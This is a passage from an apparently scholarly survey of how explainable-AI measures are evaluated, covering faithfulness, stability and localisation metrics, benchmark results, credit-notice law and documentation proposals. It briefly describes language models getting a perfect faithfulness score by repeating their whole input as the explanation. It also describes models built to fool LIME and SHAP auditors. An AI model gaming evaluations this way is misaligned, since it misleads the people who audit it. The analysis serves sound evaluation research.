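where *x* with the subscript *R* contains only the rationale, and *x* with the subscript \\*R* contains everything else. Suppose a model gives a film review a score of 0.9 for "negative", and the rationale is the words "dull" and "lifeless". If those words alone score 0.8, sufficiency is 0.1. Lower is better, because the words nearly support the prediction by themselves. If the review without them scores 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.6, and higher is better.

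Both results depend on how many words the rationale contains. A deletion curve avoids the choice by deleting the features one after another, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and recording the score each time. The average drop over *L* deletions is

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x)-s(x_{\setminus S_k})\bigr]$$

where *S* with the subscript *k* is the set of the *k* highest-ranked features, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". A good ranking makes the score fall early, so higher is better. An insertion curve does the reverse. It starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, and a good ranking makes the score rise early.

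These measures use only the order of the features. Infidelity also checks the numbers in an attribution φ, by asking how well they predict what happens when the input changes:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

*I* is a random change to the input. The first term is the change in score that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual change, so lower is better. Faithfulness correlation is less sensitive to scale. It replaces many random sets of features and calculates the correlation between the drop in score and the sum of the attributions in each set. A correlation of 1 means that the drop increases exactly linearly with the sum, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

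An assessor also has to choose how to delete part of an input. In text, this may mean removing a word. In an image, it may mean painting pixels black or grey, blurring them or filling the gap with a plausible background. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* that deletion results are highly sensitive to this choice. The network's confidence may fall because a half-black X-ray differs so much from its training images, even if the black area covers nothing the network relied on.

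### A model with two best explanations

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanations even when the model is simple enough to write down. Take an invented credit model with three inputs, each 0 or 1. The inputs *x₁* and *x₂* are reports of the same missed payment from two credit bureaus, and *x₃* records high debts. The model's risk score is

$$s=0.6\cdot\max(x_1,x_2)+0.4\cdot x_3$$

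The applicant has a 1 for every input, so the score is 1. Deleting an input means setting that input to 0. Suppose one rationale contains only *x₁* and another only *x₃*. The score is 0.6 with *x₁* alone and 0.4 with *x₃* alone, so their sufficiency values are 0.4 and 0.6. Lower sufficiency is better, so *x₁* is the better rationale by that measure. But deleting *x₁* doesn't change the score, because the other bureau still reports the missed payment, so its comprehensiveness is 0. Deleting *x₃* lowers the score to 0.6, so its comprehensiveness is 0.4, which is better because higher comprehensiveness is preferred.

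Sufficiency and comprehensiveness still rank rationales differently when a second feature is added. The pair *x₁* and *x₃* has a perfect sufficiency of 0, compared with 0.4 for *x₁* and *x₂*. But *x₁* and *x₂* has the better comprehensiveness, at 0.6 compared with 0.4.

Deletion and insertion curves also conflict. The table shows their averages for three rankings of the features, which cover all the possibilities because swapping *x₁* and *x₂* makes no difference.

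| Ranking in the explanation | Average drop during deletion (higher is better) | Average score during insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| *x₃*, *x₁*, *x₂* | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| *x₁*, *x₂*, *x₃* | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| *x₁*, *x₃*, *x₂* | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The best ranking on insertion is the worst on deletion.

Changing the settings for infidelity can even reverse which attribution scores better. With deleted inputs set to 0, SHAP gives the three inputs 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, while a rival attribution gives them 0, 0 and 0.4. If the assessor deletes one input at a time, infidelity is 0.06 for SHAP and 0 for the rival, which correctly predicts the effect of each deletion. If the assessor deletes two at a time, infidelity is still 0.06 for SHAP but 0.12 for the rival, which fails to predict the large drop in the model's output when both bureaus' reports are deleted.

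Shanklin and colleagues prove more generally that these measures can conflict even when the model doesn't behave strangely. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no inputs, whose score never falls when an input changes from 0 to 1. They compare three attributions for the same output, and one comes first on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. A developer who picks the measure after seeing the results could therefore present any of the three as the most faithful.

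### Stability, simplicity and location

Other measures score qualities that people want from an explanation besides faithfulness. One is stability. Two nearly identical X-rays with the same diagnosis should get similar explanations, and max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution that a small change in the input can cause:

$$\text{max-sensitivity}=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\;\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert$$

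Software estimates it by trying a few random changes within the distance *r*. A lower score is better, but a method that returned the same heatmap for every patient would get a perfect 0.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, measure a different kind of stability. They train several copies of a network, leaving a different part of the data out of each, and compare the copies' explanations of an image that one copy trained on and another did not. If both copies classify the image correctly, their explanations should be similar. If only one does, their explanations should differ. Unlike faithfulness measures, this takes the network's performance into account. They point out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a network that guesses at random.

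Complexity measures how widely an attribution spreads its weight. It first converts the attributions into shares *p* of their total size and then computes the entropy of the shares:

$$\text{complexity}=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k|\phi_k|}$$

A lower complexity score means a simpler explanation. In the credit example, the rival attribution scores 0 because all its weight is on high debts. SHAP's attribution scores 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three features. The rival is easier to read, but an applicant who saw it would not learn about the missed payment. Sparseness is a similar measure based on the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. A higher sparseness score means the weight is concentrated on fewer features.

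Localisation measures apply to images in which somebody has marked the object. The Pointing Game counts how often the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside a box around the object. Its energy-based version uses the whole heatmap and, usually, a more exact outline *M*:

$$\text{energy inside the object}=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i}{\sum_i\phi_i}$$

A high localisation score shows that the heatmap matches the outline a person drew, so the score measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. For the classifier that recognised leopards by the dark top edge of the photograph, a faithful heatmap would highlight that edge and get a lower score than a misleading one that highlighted the leopard.

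### Quantus and OpenXAI

Quantus is an open-source Python library, first released in 2022, that computes more than 35 explanation measures, including all the kinds described above. The user supplies a model, some inputs and their attributions, and the library returns a score for each measure. It doesn't combine the scores or rank them by importance.

OpenXAI (Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) packages datasets, trained models, explanation methods and measures, mostly for tabular data such as loan applications, and has public leaderboards. For a logistic regression, it can compare an explanation directly with the model's known coefficients. For other models, it uses measures such as the *prediction gap on important features*, which adds random noise to the highest-ranked features and averages the size of the change in the output. A companion measure adds noise to the remaining features, where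 a small change is better.

Libraries like these save work and make evaluations easier to repeat, but the user still has to choose the settings. Elangovan and Ting cite Quantus's own developers as showing that results are highly sensitive to the choice of measure and its parameters. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys of explanation measures and found that papers often use the same name for different calculations, or different names for the same property. A hospital comparing two vendors' "faithfulness" scores would have to check that both used the same formula, method of deleting inputs and number of trials.

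### Several faithfulness measures agree on documents

In 2024, Klein and colleagues used their LATEC benchmark to test 17 explanation methods with 20 measures in 7,560 combinations. According to Elangovan and Ting, it showed that the measures conflict and that the resulting rankings of methods are unreliable. More recent experiments show more clearly which measures conflict.

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) studied networks that process scanned documents, for example to sort letters from invoices or find the total on a receipt. They applied 13 explanation methods to four networks and eight datasets, and scored the explanations with 17 measures. They then compared how the faithfulness measures ranked the methods, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

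Five faithfulness measures correlated strongly with one another: sufficiency, the deletion curve, faithfulness correlation, and two others that also delete features in order of importance. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlated moderately with them, at about 0.5 to 0.65. The credit example shows that sufficiency and deletion can conflict on a single case, but on these documents they still ranked the methods in a similar order overall.

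Infidelity did not correlate with any of the other faithfulness measures, and Saifullah and colleagues found that it gave nearly the same score to almost every explanation method. Another measure, monotonicity, is 1 if the score moves steadily in one direction as features change and 0 if it does not. Even slight noise in the curve produces a 0, so nearly every method got 0. Saifullah and colleagues consider both measures unsuitable for this kind of network.

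Agreement between the other measures is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. They all replace parts of the document and track how the score changes, and the researchers used the same replacement values for every measure. If those values confused the networks, the measures would share the error. Occlusion, the explanation method that did best overall, also works by covering parts of the input, and it used the same replacement values as the tests. Fel and colleagues had warned that faithfulness measures might favour explanation methods that rely on the same replacement. Saifullah and colleagues tried to limit the problem by choosing the replacements that reduced the networks' accuracy least.

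Measures of simplicity agreed less closely. Complexity, sparseness and a count of the features with noticeable weight correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66. Effective complexity, which measures how many features the network needs, barely correlated with them.

### A stable explanation can be a poor one

Measures of different qualities are likely to agree less. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, used Quantus to score 13 explanation methods on 1,000 photographs and eight image networks. One network was convolutional, an older design that builds up an image from small neighbouring areas. The other seven were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information between them.

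RISE, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records which parts were visible when the score was high, was the most stable method on average. It came last on sparseness because its heatmaps were the most diffuse. LIME came first on sparseness but was significantly less stable than RISE, so the two measures rank these methods in opposite order. Nishankar and colleagues point out that LIME's advantage is partly an artefact, because it works with large patches instead of single pixels and so produces concentrated heatmaps regardless of what the network relied on.

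Attention rollout, which traces how a transformer passes information between patches, is a clearer example of why stability is not enough. On the one network where it applies, it was about twice as stable as the next best method. But the highest point in its heatmaps fell inside the box around the object only 64% of the time, compared with about 61% for a randomly chosen point. The heatmaps were nearly flat, so there was little in them to change.

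Averages can also hide how a method behaves on most images. Grad-CAM++, which highlights image regions using signals from a late layer of the network, looked extremely unstable on the same transformer. When the researchers ran it again on 100 images, its mean max-sensitivity was 18.1, but the median was 2.0 and the worst image scored 523. A few extreme images accounted for most of the mean, so a developer needs to see the whole distribution.

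### Two localisation measures, one perfect score

The Pointing Game and its energy-based version both measure localisation, but Grad-CAM, a simpler method related to Grad-CAM++, looks very different depending on which is used. The table shows Grad-CAM's scores on four of the networks in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark. The last row gives the approximate score of a random heatmap.

| Network | Pointing Game | Energy inside the object |
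|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MaxViT-S (transformer) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (transformer) | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random heatmap | 0.61 | 0.18 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM got a perfect Pointing Game score because its highest point was inside the box in every photograph, but only about half of the heatmap's weight was on the object. Almost any compact, central heatmap scores well on this measure, because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average and tend to be in the middle. A vendor could truthfully report the perfect score without mentioning the weight on the background.

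The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Under the energy-based version, another method, VarGrad, equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT-B2 under both measures, so in this benchmark they were more consistent about bad explanations than about good ones.

### Faithfulness correlation on photographs

Faithfulness correlation had agreed well with other measures on the documents, but it hardly distinguished the explanation methods on the photographs. The averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, where 1 would be perfect, and scores for single images varied by about 0.23 in either direction. Averaging over 1,000 images removes much of that noise, but no method consistently scored highest across the eight networks. The test for a difference between the methods gave a *p*-value of 0.57, so the results could easily have arisen even if all the methods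 were equally good.

The settings probably made the measure less able to distinguish between explanations. Each trial changed 224 points, the Quantus default, in an image of 50,176 pixels. That is less than half a percent of the image, and a network may barely react to so small a change. Nishankar and colleagues also removed the minus signs from all attributions before scoring them, which erased the distinction between pixels that counted for the predicted class and pixels that counted against it. To save computing time, they cut the number of trials per image from 100 to 20. They say the result applies to this configuration, but a developer who accepts the default number of points may also get scores that can't separate good explanations from bad ones.

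A related measure, faithfulness estimate, deletes pixels in order of importance and came closer to distinguishing between the methods. But its score for Grad-CAM was 0.229 on the convolutional network and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. A negative score means the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest tended to matter less than those it ranked lower.

### Testing the measures on damaged explanations

When two measures disagree about real explanations, nobody knows which is right. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoided this problem by deliberately damaging explanations, so they knew in advance which version was better.

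They used tabular data and four explanation methods: LIME, SHAP, and two that draw a curve for each feature showing how the prediction changes with the feature's value. They also converted LIME's and SHAP's attributions into curves. Their own measure of quality is how accurately someone could predict the model's output for new cases by reading each feature's effect off its curve and adding the effects up. Predicting this way requires no further training, so a good score has to come from the explanation.

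The researchers compared their measure with five established ones on 13 real datasets. They used four types of model and 20 random splits of each dataset, which gave 1,040 settings, and in each setting they ranked the four explanation methods by every measure. The rankings from the new measure agreed moderately with those from the other two measures of faithfulness, with an average correlation of 0.45 for faithfulness correlation and 0.43 for infidelity. They had almost no correlation (0.00 to 0.04) with the rankings from max-sensitivity, which measures stability, or from complexity and sparseness, which measure simplicity.

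For the damage test, the researchers added noise to the curves or shuffled the values along them. Shuffling keeps the size of every effect but attaches it to the wrong value. For example, a large increase in risk at an income of $20,000 might end up at $90,000. The table shows how often each measure gave the intact explanation a better score than the damaged one. Random guessing would score 50%. The average also includes an intermediate level of noise.

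| Measure | Light noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's measure | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

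Faithfulness correlation did very well here, where each trial replaced 30% of the features instead of under half a percent of an image. Selbæk and Hammer found no statistically significant difference between it and their own measure, and they don't claim that theirs is better. Infidelity detected heavy noise well but usually scored the shuffled explanation better than the intact one. Together with its results on documents, this is a strong reason not to rely on infidelity alone.

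The damaged explanation scored better on complexity and sparseness about two times out of three. Random noise tends to exaggerate a few features, which makes the explanation look simpler. Neither measure is meant to detect errors, but someone who reads a table of Quantus scores and takes "simpler" to mean "better" would often choose the damaged explanation.

Max-sensitivity's good result also needs careful interpretation. Noise and shuffling make a smooth curve jagged, so a small change in the input can cause a large change in the attribution. A curve that was smooth but wrong would probably pass the max-sensitivity check. The test also damaged the curves, while several of the measures use attributions derived from them. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that damaging the attributions directly might give a different ranking.

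### A ranking from one network may not hold for another

Even with a reliable measure, a published ranking of explanation methods may not apply to a hospital's own network. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each of eight networks, then compared the rankings for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35, clearly above chance but far below the 1.0 of identical rankings. Between the convolutional network and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. Grad-CAM had an excellent score on ResNet-50, but on EfficientViT-B2 its explanations pointed to the object less often than random ones.

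The reverse problem arises when someone uses explanations to compare networks. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and all three reached an AUC above 0.99. They then measured how much each network's heatmaps changed during the last stage of training by calculating the overlap between the areas highlighted before and after that stage. To keep changes in accuracy from affecting the result, they used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

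| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately, but DenseNet201 had the most stable ones with Grad-CAM++. For X-rays showing COVID-19, the overlap for InceptionV3 fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. The experiment covers only three networks and two closely related explanation methods, and ResNet50V2 ranked last with both. Still, a manufacturer with an InceptionV3 model could make its explanations look more stable than a competitor's by reporting only the LayerCAM figure.

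### Highly ranked methods that contradict each other

Saifullah and colleagues show that a lender or hospital may not solve its original problem just by choosing the explanation methods with the best scores. Occlusion, integrated gradients and raw attention, which uses the network's own attention weights, did best across the study's measures, and all three were also among the top four for faithfulness.

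The researchers then used these methods to find out what the network LayoutLMv3 relied on when sorting scanned documents into types such as letters and budgets. For each document, they took the most important tenth of the features and counted how many came from the page's image and how many from its text. With raw attention, up to 80% came from the image. Occlusion also attributed importance mainly to the image, but gave the text and its position on the page a moderate role. Integrated gradients attributed most of the importance to the text.

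For the same network and documents, an insurer would get opposite answers from raw attention and integrated gradients about whether the network relied on the text of its letters or only on their layout. Saifullah and colleagues recommend occlusion because it was the most consistently faithful method in their tests and its explanations were easier to interpret. But occlusion is slow, and on photographs it took Nishankar and colleagues 11 seconds per image, about 400 times as long as Grad-CAM.

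## Why is there no standard measure of explainability?

An insurer that gets opposite answers from two highly rated explanation methods needs an agreed way to choose between them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 400 measures of explanation quality from 362 publications, but few came with a threshold for a good score, and none has become standard. Researchers have suggested several causes, some much harder to remove than others.

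### Nobody has the right answers

Testers can judge whether an explanation is right only if they already know what the network based its output on, which is what they wanted to learn from the explanation.

Looking at an explanation doesn't show whether the explanation method works. If a heatmap highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, the network may have relied on that part, or the method may have failed. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that if the heatmap highlights the right part, such as the lungs, the network and the method may both be working or both be faulty.

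Many researchers build cases in which they know the correct explanation. The largest group of measures in Dembinsky and colleagues' collection, with 119 references, uses artificial or specially annotated datasets. A measure that works on these may fail on a hospital's own network, where nobody has a correct explanation to check it against.

Measures give conflicting results even when the model is fully known, so the lack of right answers can't be the only cause. The invented credit model with reports from two bureaus can be written in one line, yet sufficiency and comprehensiveness give higher scores to different explanations of it. Selbæk and Hammer cite 2025 work by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in which several faithfulness measures gave wrong scores on transparent models whose correct scores were known.

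### Deleting features makes unfamiliar inputs

Most faithfulness measures delete features, which can lower a network's confidence just by making the input unusual. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that these measures don't check whether the altered input still resembles the training data.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Back to the Baseline* that the ranking of explanation methods changes greatly depending on what replaces the deleted pixels. They used the deletion curve to score more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and varied only the replacement (black, an average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels, among others).

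They proved that this happens even in a linear model. Suppose the inputs are 0.1 and 1, and the model multiplies the first by 5 and the second by 1, then adds the results. Setting the first input to zero changes the output by 0.5, and setting the second to zero changes it by 1, so the second looks more important. Adding noise of 0.5 changes the output by 2.5 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks more important. Methods that account for both an input's value and its weight, such as occlusion and integrated gradients, and methods that report only the weight, such as saliency maps, all describe the model correctly, but the former score best when inputs are set to zero and the latter score best when noise is added.

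The insertion curve seemed more reliable because its ranking of methods changed much less across 11 replacements. But 80% of the insertion score built up while the images were still very unlike the training data. Insertion starts from an image that contains only the replacement, so it favours methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is right.

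An ideal replacement would remove information and still leave an image that is ordinary to the network. No existing replacement did both, and those that removed more information generally produced stranger images. Many images made up entirely of a replacement still led the network to predict a class with confidence. Picard and colleagues generated a new replacement for each network, an image that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. It balanced the two goals better than the existing replacements did, but using a different replacement for each network makes their scores harder to compare.

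Researchers can also retrain the network on images with the features already deleted, so that its training data includes such gaps. Hooker and colleagues did this in 2019 with a benchmark called ROAR, and Elangovan and Ting report that many popular explanation methods did no better on it than choosing features at random. However, a retrained network may rely on different features from the one the hospital uses.

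### Inconsistent names and scores that reward copying

Inconsistent names make these problems harder to notice. Some papers call faithfulness "fidelity" or "completeness", and Dembinsky and colleagues found similar confusion over "interpretability", "transparency" and "explainability". A shared vocabulary would keep buyers from comparing scores that measure different things, but the measures would still conflict. For example, a 2020 paper by DeYoung and colleagues clearly defines both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, yet the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

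A more serious obstacle is that a method can score well without describing the model any better. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) gives an example from language models that explain their own answers. The tester inserts a word into the input. If the word affects the model's answer, the explanation should mention it. A model that repeats the whole input as its explanation always mentions the word, so it gets a perfect score of 1 without showing which words mattered.

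The choice of settings can also determine in advance which explanation method scores best. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out that a tester who chooses the right kind of noise can make one of OpenXAI's measures, the prediction gap on important features, reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly. That method then gets a perfect score.

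If a regulator made one measure compulsory, vendors would have a strong reason to look for such loopholes. Some measures are much easier to exploit than others, though, so this risk is mainly a reason to test a measure before adopting it.

### Equal predictions, different workings

A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well on the same task. For example, two networks might recognise ships equally well, one by the hull and the other by the surrounding water. Rawal and colleagues argue that a good measure of explainability should reveal such differences, because a buyer may want to use explanations to choose between equally accurate models.

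Measures that compare an explanation with a fixed answer miss differences between networks. Suppose one network recognizes ships by the hull and another by the surrounding water. If the fixed answer is an outline of the ship, a heatmap of the hull gets the best score for both networks, although it is false for the one that relies on water.

A fixed answer can be too coarse even when it comes from the model itself. Several common measures check only whether an explanation ranks the features in the right order and gives them the right signs. Suppose one linear model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two features, and another has weights of 0.5 and 0.3. These measures give any explanation the same score for both models, although the first feature counts about 2.3 times as much as the second in one model and about 1.7 times as much in the other.

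An answer key for a whole task, such as a set of outlined ships, therefore can't serve as a standard of faithfulness, because each network would need its own key.

Measures that change the input do respond to differences between models, but a dishonest developer can exploit them. Rawal and colleagues repeated an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. The attacker builds a model that decides by sex or race in realistic cases but by a harmless feature in artificial ones. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial cases, so their explanations present the harmless feature as the main reason for its decisions.

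The researchers built ten such models from one dataset on credit and two on criminal justice. For each model, they checked whether a measure scored explanations that named the protected feature higher than those that named a harmless one. The prediction gap on important features failed this test for three of the ten models, and the companion measure, which adds noise to the remaining features, failed it for seven.

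Rawal and colleagues' own measure, AXE, passed for all ten. For each case, AXE finds the most similar cases in the dataset, comparing them only on the features that the explanation ranks highest. It then predicts the model's output from the outputs for those cases, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Explanations that named the protected feature scored 0.955 to 1, and those that named a harmless one scored 0.680 to 0.765. The attacker has nothing to exploit because AXE never creates artificial cases.

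But this also means that AXE can't distinguish between models that give the same output for every case in the dataset. Suppose the two credit bureaus always agree in the data, and a model reads only the first bureau's report. An explanation that names the second bureau gets an equally high score. To find out which report the model reads without inspecting its weights, a tester has to change one report and not the other, which creates an applicant unlike any in the data. A measure that avoids unfamiliar inputs is therefore less able to tell models apart, and a tester has to decide whether avoiding those inputs matters more than telling the models apart.

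### Three choices in every faithfulness test

Shanklin and colleagues think the conflict goes deeper than faulty measurement. They rewrite eight faithfulness measures in a common form:

$$\text{faithfulness}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

Here *e* is the explanation and *s* is the model's score for the output being explained. The tester chooses a set of comparisons ν, each between the original input and an altered version. A rule ℓ rates how strongly the model's response to each comparison supports the explanation, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines these ratings into one number. The table shows these choices for five of the measures.

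| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | None needed, one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Everything except the rationale | The score falls | None needed, one comparison |
| Deletion curve (AOPC) | Inputs without the highest-ranked features, for several numbers of features | The score falls | Average |
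| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | The score changes by the amount the attribution predicts | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs without random sets of features | The score falls more when the deleted attributions are larger | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve differ only in their altered inputs. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also have opposite ideas of a favourable response.

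Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for the disagreement and favour the third. First, researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. Second, they might agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments with different errors, in which case better instruments would bring the results together. Third, they might share a general idea of faithfulness that leaves important choices open. Each formula defines a different quantity, so the measures would conflict even if testers could compute them all perfectly.

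They also argue that an explanation doesn't specify which claim about the model is being made. If a program highlights "dull" and "lifeless" in a film review, this could mean that the model's output would change without those words, or that those words alone would be enough to produce it. Faithfulness requires the claim to be accurate, so somebody has to decide which claim is meant before testing it.

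This explains the credit model with two bureaus better than the other causes do. The first bureau's report rates well on sufficiency because it is enough for a fairly high risk score, and poorly on comprehensiveness because the model can do without it, and both ratings are correct.

The analysis covers only measures that judge an explanation by the model's scores on different inputs, so one would expect all eight to share that idea of accuracy. On a rival view, an explanation is faithful only if it matches the network's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues restrict their conclusion to attributions and rationales, and their scheme also leaves out tests that retrain the model.

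### What US law settles about credit denials

If the general idea of explainability leaves choices open, the intended use may settle them. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit. Amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act introduced this requirement in 1976, and a federal rule called Regulation B implements it.

The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the notice to be faithful to the model. The stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, which they would fail to do if a lender could give a harmless reason in place of the real one. The fairwashed credit model in Rawal and colleagues' experiment would produce a notice with such a substitute reason.

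The official interpretation doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the law and the interpretation that Shanklin and colleagues rely on remain in force.

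Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices in 2022. It groups related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, and uses the Shapley calculation to divide the difference in risk among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among notices with the same number of reasons, this procedure selects the one that scores best on a variant of faithfulness correlation, so it contains a faithfulness test. They also examine whether the law supports the choices built into the procedure.

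The law gives some support for using a reference profile close to the approval threshold, but does not require it. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. A reference near the threshold suits both purposes. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, but the other uses the average of all applicants. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, although its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

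The law leaves open how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments separately add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. (The units are log-odds, a rescaled probability of default.)

| Factor | Shapley share | Drop in risk score if the applicant corrects only this factor |
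|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the lender instead ranks factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, the notice lists credit history and use of credit. The Shapley notice could hurt an applicant whose use of credit is recorded incorrectly, because it gives them no cause to check that record.

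When either of two bad entries is enough to trigger a penalty, ranking by single corrections gives neither any weight, because correcting only one changes nothing. In the example, correcting both factors listed by this method would lower the score by only 4, because the two share a single effect. Correcting both factors in the Shapley notice would lower it by 5.5. The best pair to correct is late payments and either of the interacting factors, which would lower the score by 7, but neither notice lists that pair.

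Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking must still justify it. They leave the rule for a favourable response and the method of aggregation to future work. So even in lending, which has decades of legal guidance, only some of the choices in a faithfulness test are settled.

### Sorting and documenting the measures

Some researchers want to bring order to the existing measures before anyone chooses among them. Dembinsky and colleagues merged their collection into 41 groups of similar measures, a framework they call VXAI. They labelled each group by the type of explanation it applies to, by how far it interferes with the input or the model, and by which of seven qualities it tests:

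- parsimony, or how concise the explanation is
- plausibility
- coverage, or whether the method can explain every case
- fidelity, their word for faithfulness
- continuity, or whether similar cases get similar explanations
- consistency across repeated runs
- efficiency

A developer can use the labels to find, for example, a fidelity test that doesn't require retraining. The framework also shows where measures are scarce. Eighteen groups test fidelity directly, but only two test consistency and one tests efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues excluded four measures that they considered flawed or unrelated to any of the seven qualities.

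The best objection to sorting measures is that it doesn't show which one to use. A lender looking for a fidelity measure still has 18 groups to consider. Some groups also combine measures that differ only in their settings, and Picard and colleagues showed that changing the replacement pixels alone can change how explanation methods rank.

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose better documentation instead. In May 2026 they published a template for an evaluation card, which researchers would fill in whenever they introduce a measure. They would state which quality the measure tests, what assumptions it relies on, how a method could score high without deserving it, when the measure is known to fail, and what to do when it conflicts with another measure. In their sample card, for the area under the deletion curve, Gipiškis and Kurasova warn that the measure can mislead when features are highly correlated.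 They recommend preferring deletion to insertion when an auditor needs to know which features the model can't do without.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a similar checklist for attributions. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree, because no single measure is authoritative.

Cards take little effort to fill in, and they would make it harder to hide convenient settings. But researchers could fully document a bad measure, and the template doesn't require them to use a better one. Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that it also doesn't settle whether one paper's "faithfulness" means the same as another's "fidelity". The template has no field for the formula or for whether a high score is good. On the sample card, a high area under the deletion curve counts as a success, whereas Picard and colleagues look for the lowest deletion score, so a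 buyer who read both could rank two vendors in the wrong order.

### Changing what the test measures

Elangovan and Ting, whose chest X-ray networks changed places when the explanation method changed, want researchers to report stability for each pair of network and explanation method. Anyone who claims that a network's explanations are stable in general would have to test at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. Manufacturers would name their explanation method when they apply for approval, and test again if they changed it. Public leaderboards would also report how much a network's stability score *S* varies across a set of methods *A*:

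$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\bigl(S_a-\bar S\bigr)^2$$

Naming the method is a modest requirement that would prevent some misleading claims. The variance is less useful. In Elangovan and Ting's results, it is about 0.0045 for InceptionV3 and 0.0046 for ResNet50V2, although InceptionV3's explanations were far more stable with both methods. A network whose explanations were equally unstable with every method would have a variance of zero, the best possible score.

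A stronger objection is that explanation methods measure different things, so nobody should expect them to agree. Elangovan and Ting reply that this is why one method can't support a general claim. That is a good reason to test several methods, but not to penalise a network when their results differ. Elangovan and Ting also acknowledge that they measured consistency, not whether the explanations were clinically correct.

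Selbæk and Hammer propose scoring an explanation by how well its curves predict the model's outputs, which comes closest to a general test of correctness. SHAP's curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the models' outputs, and LIME's about 54%. Shuffled curves predicted the outputs less accurately than guessing the average every time.

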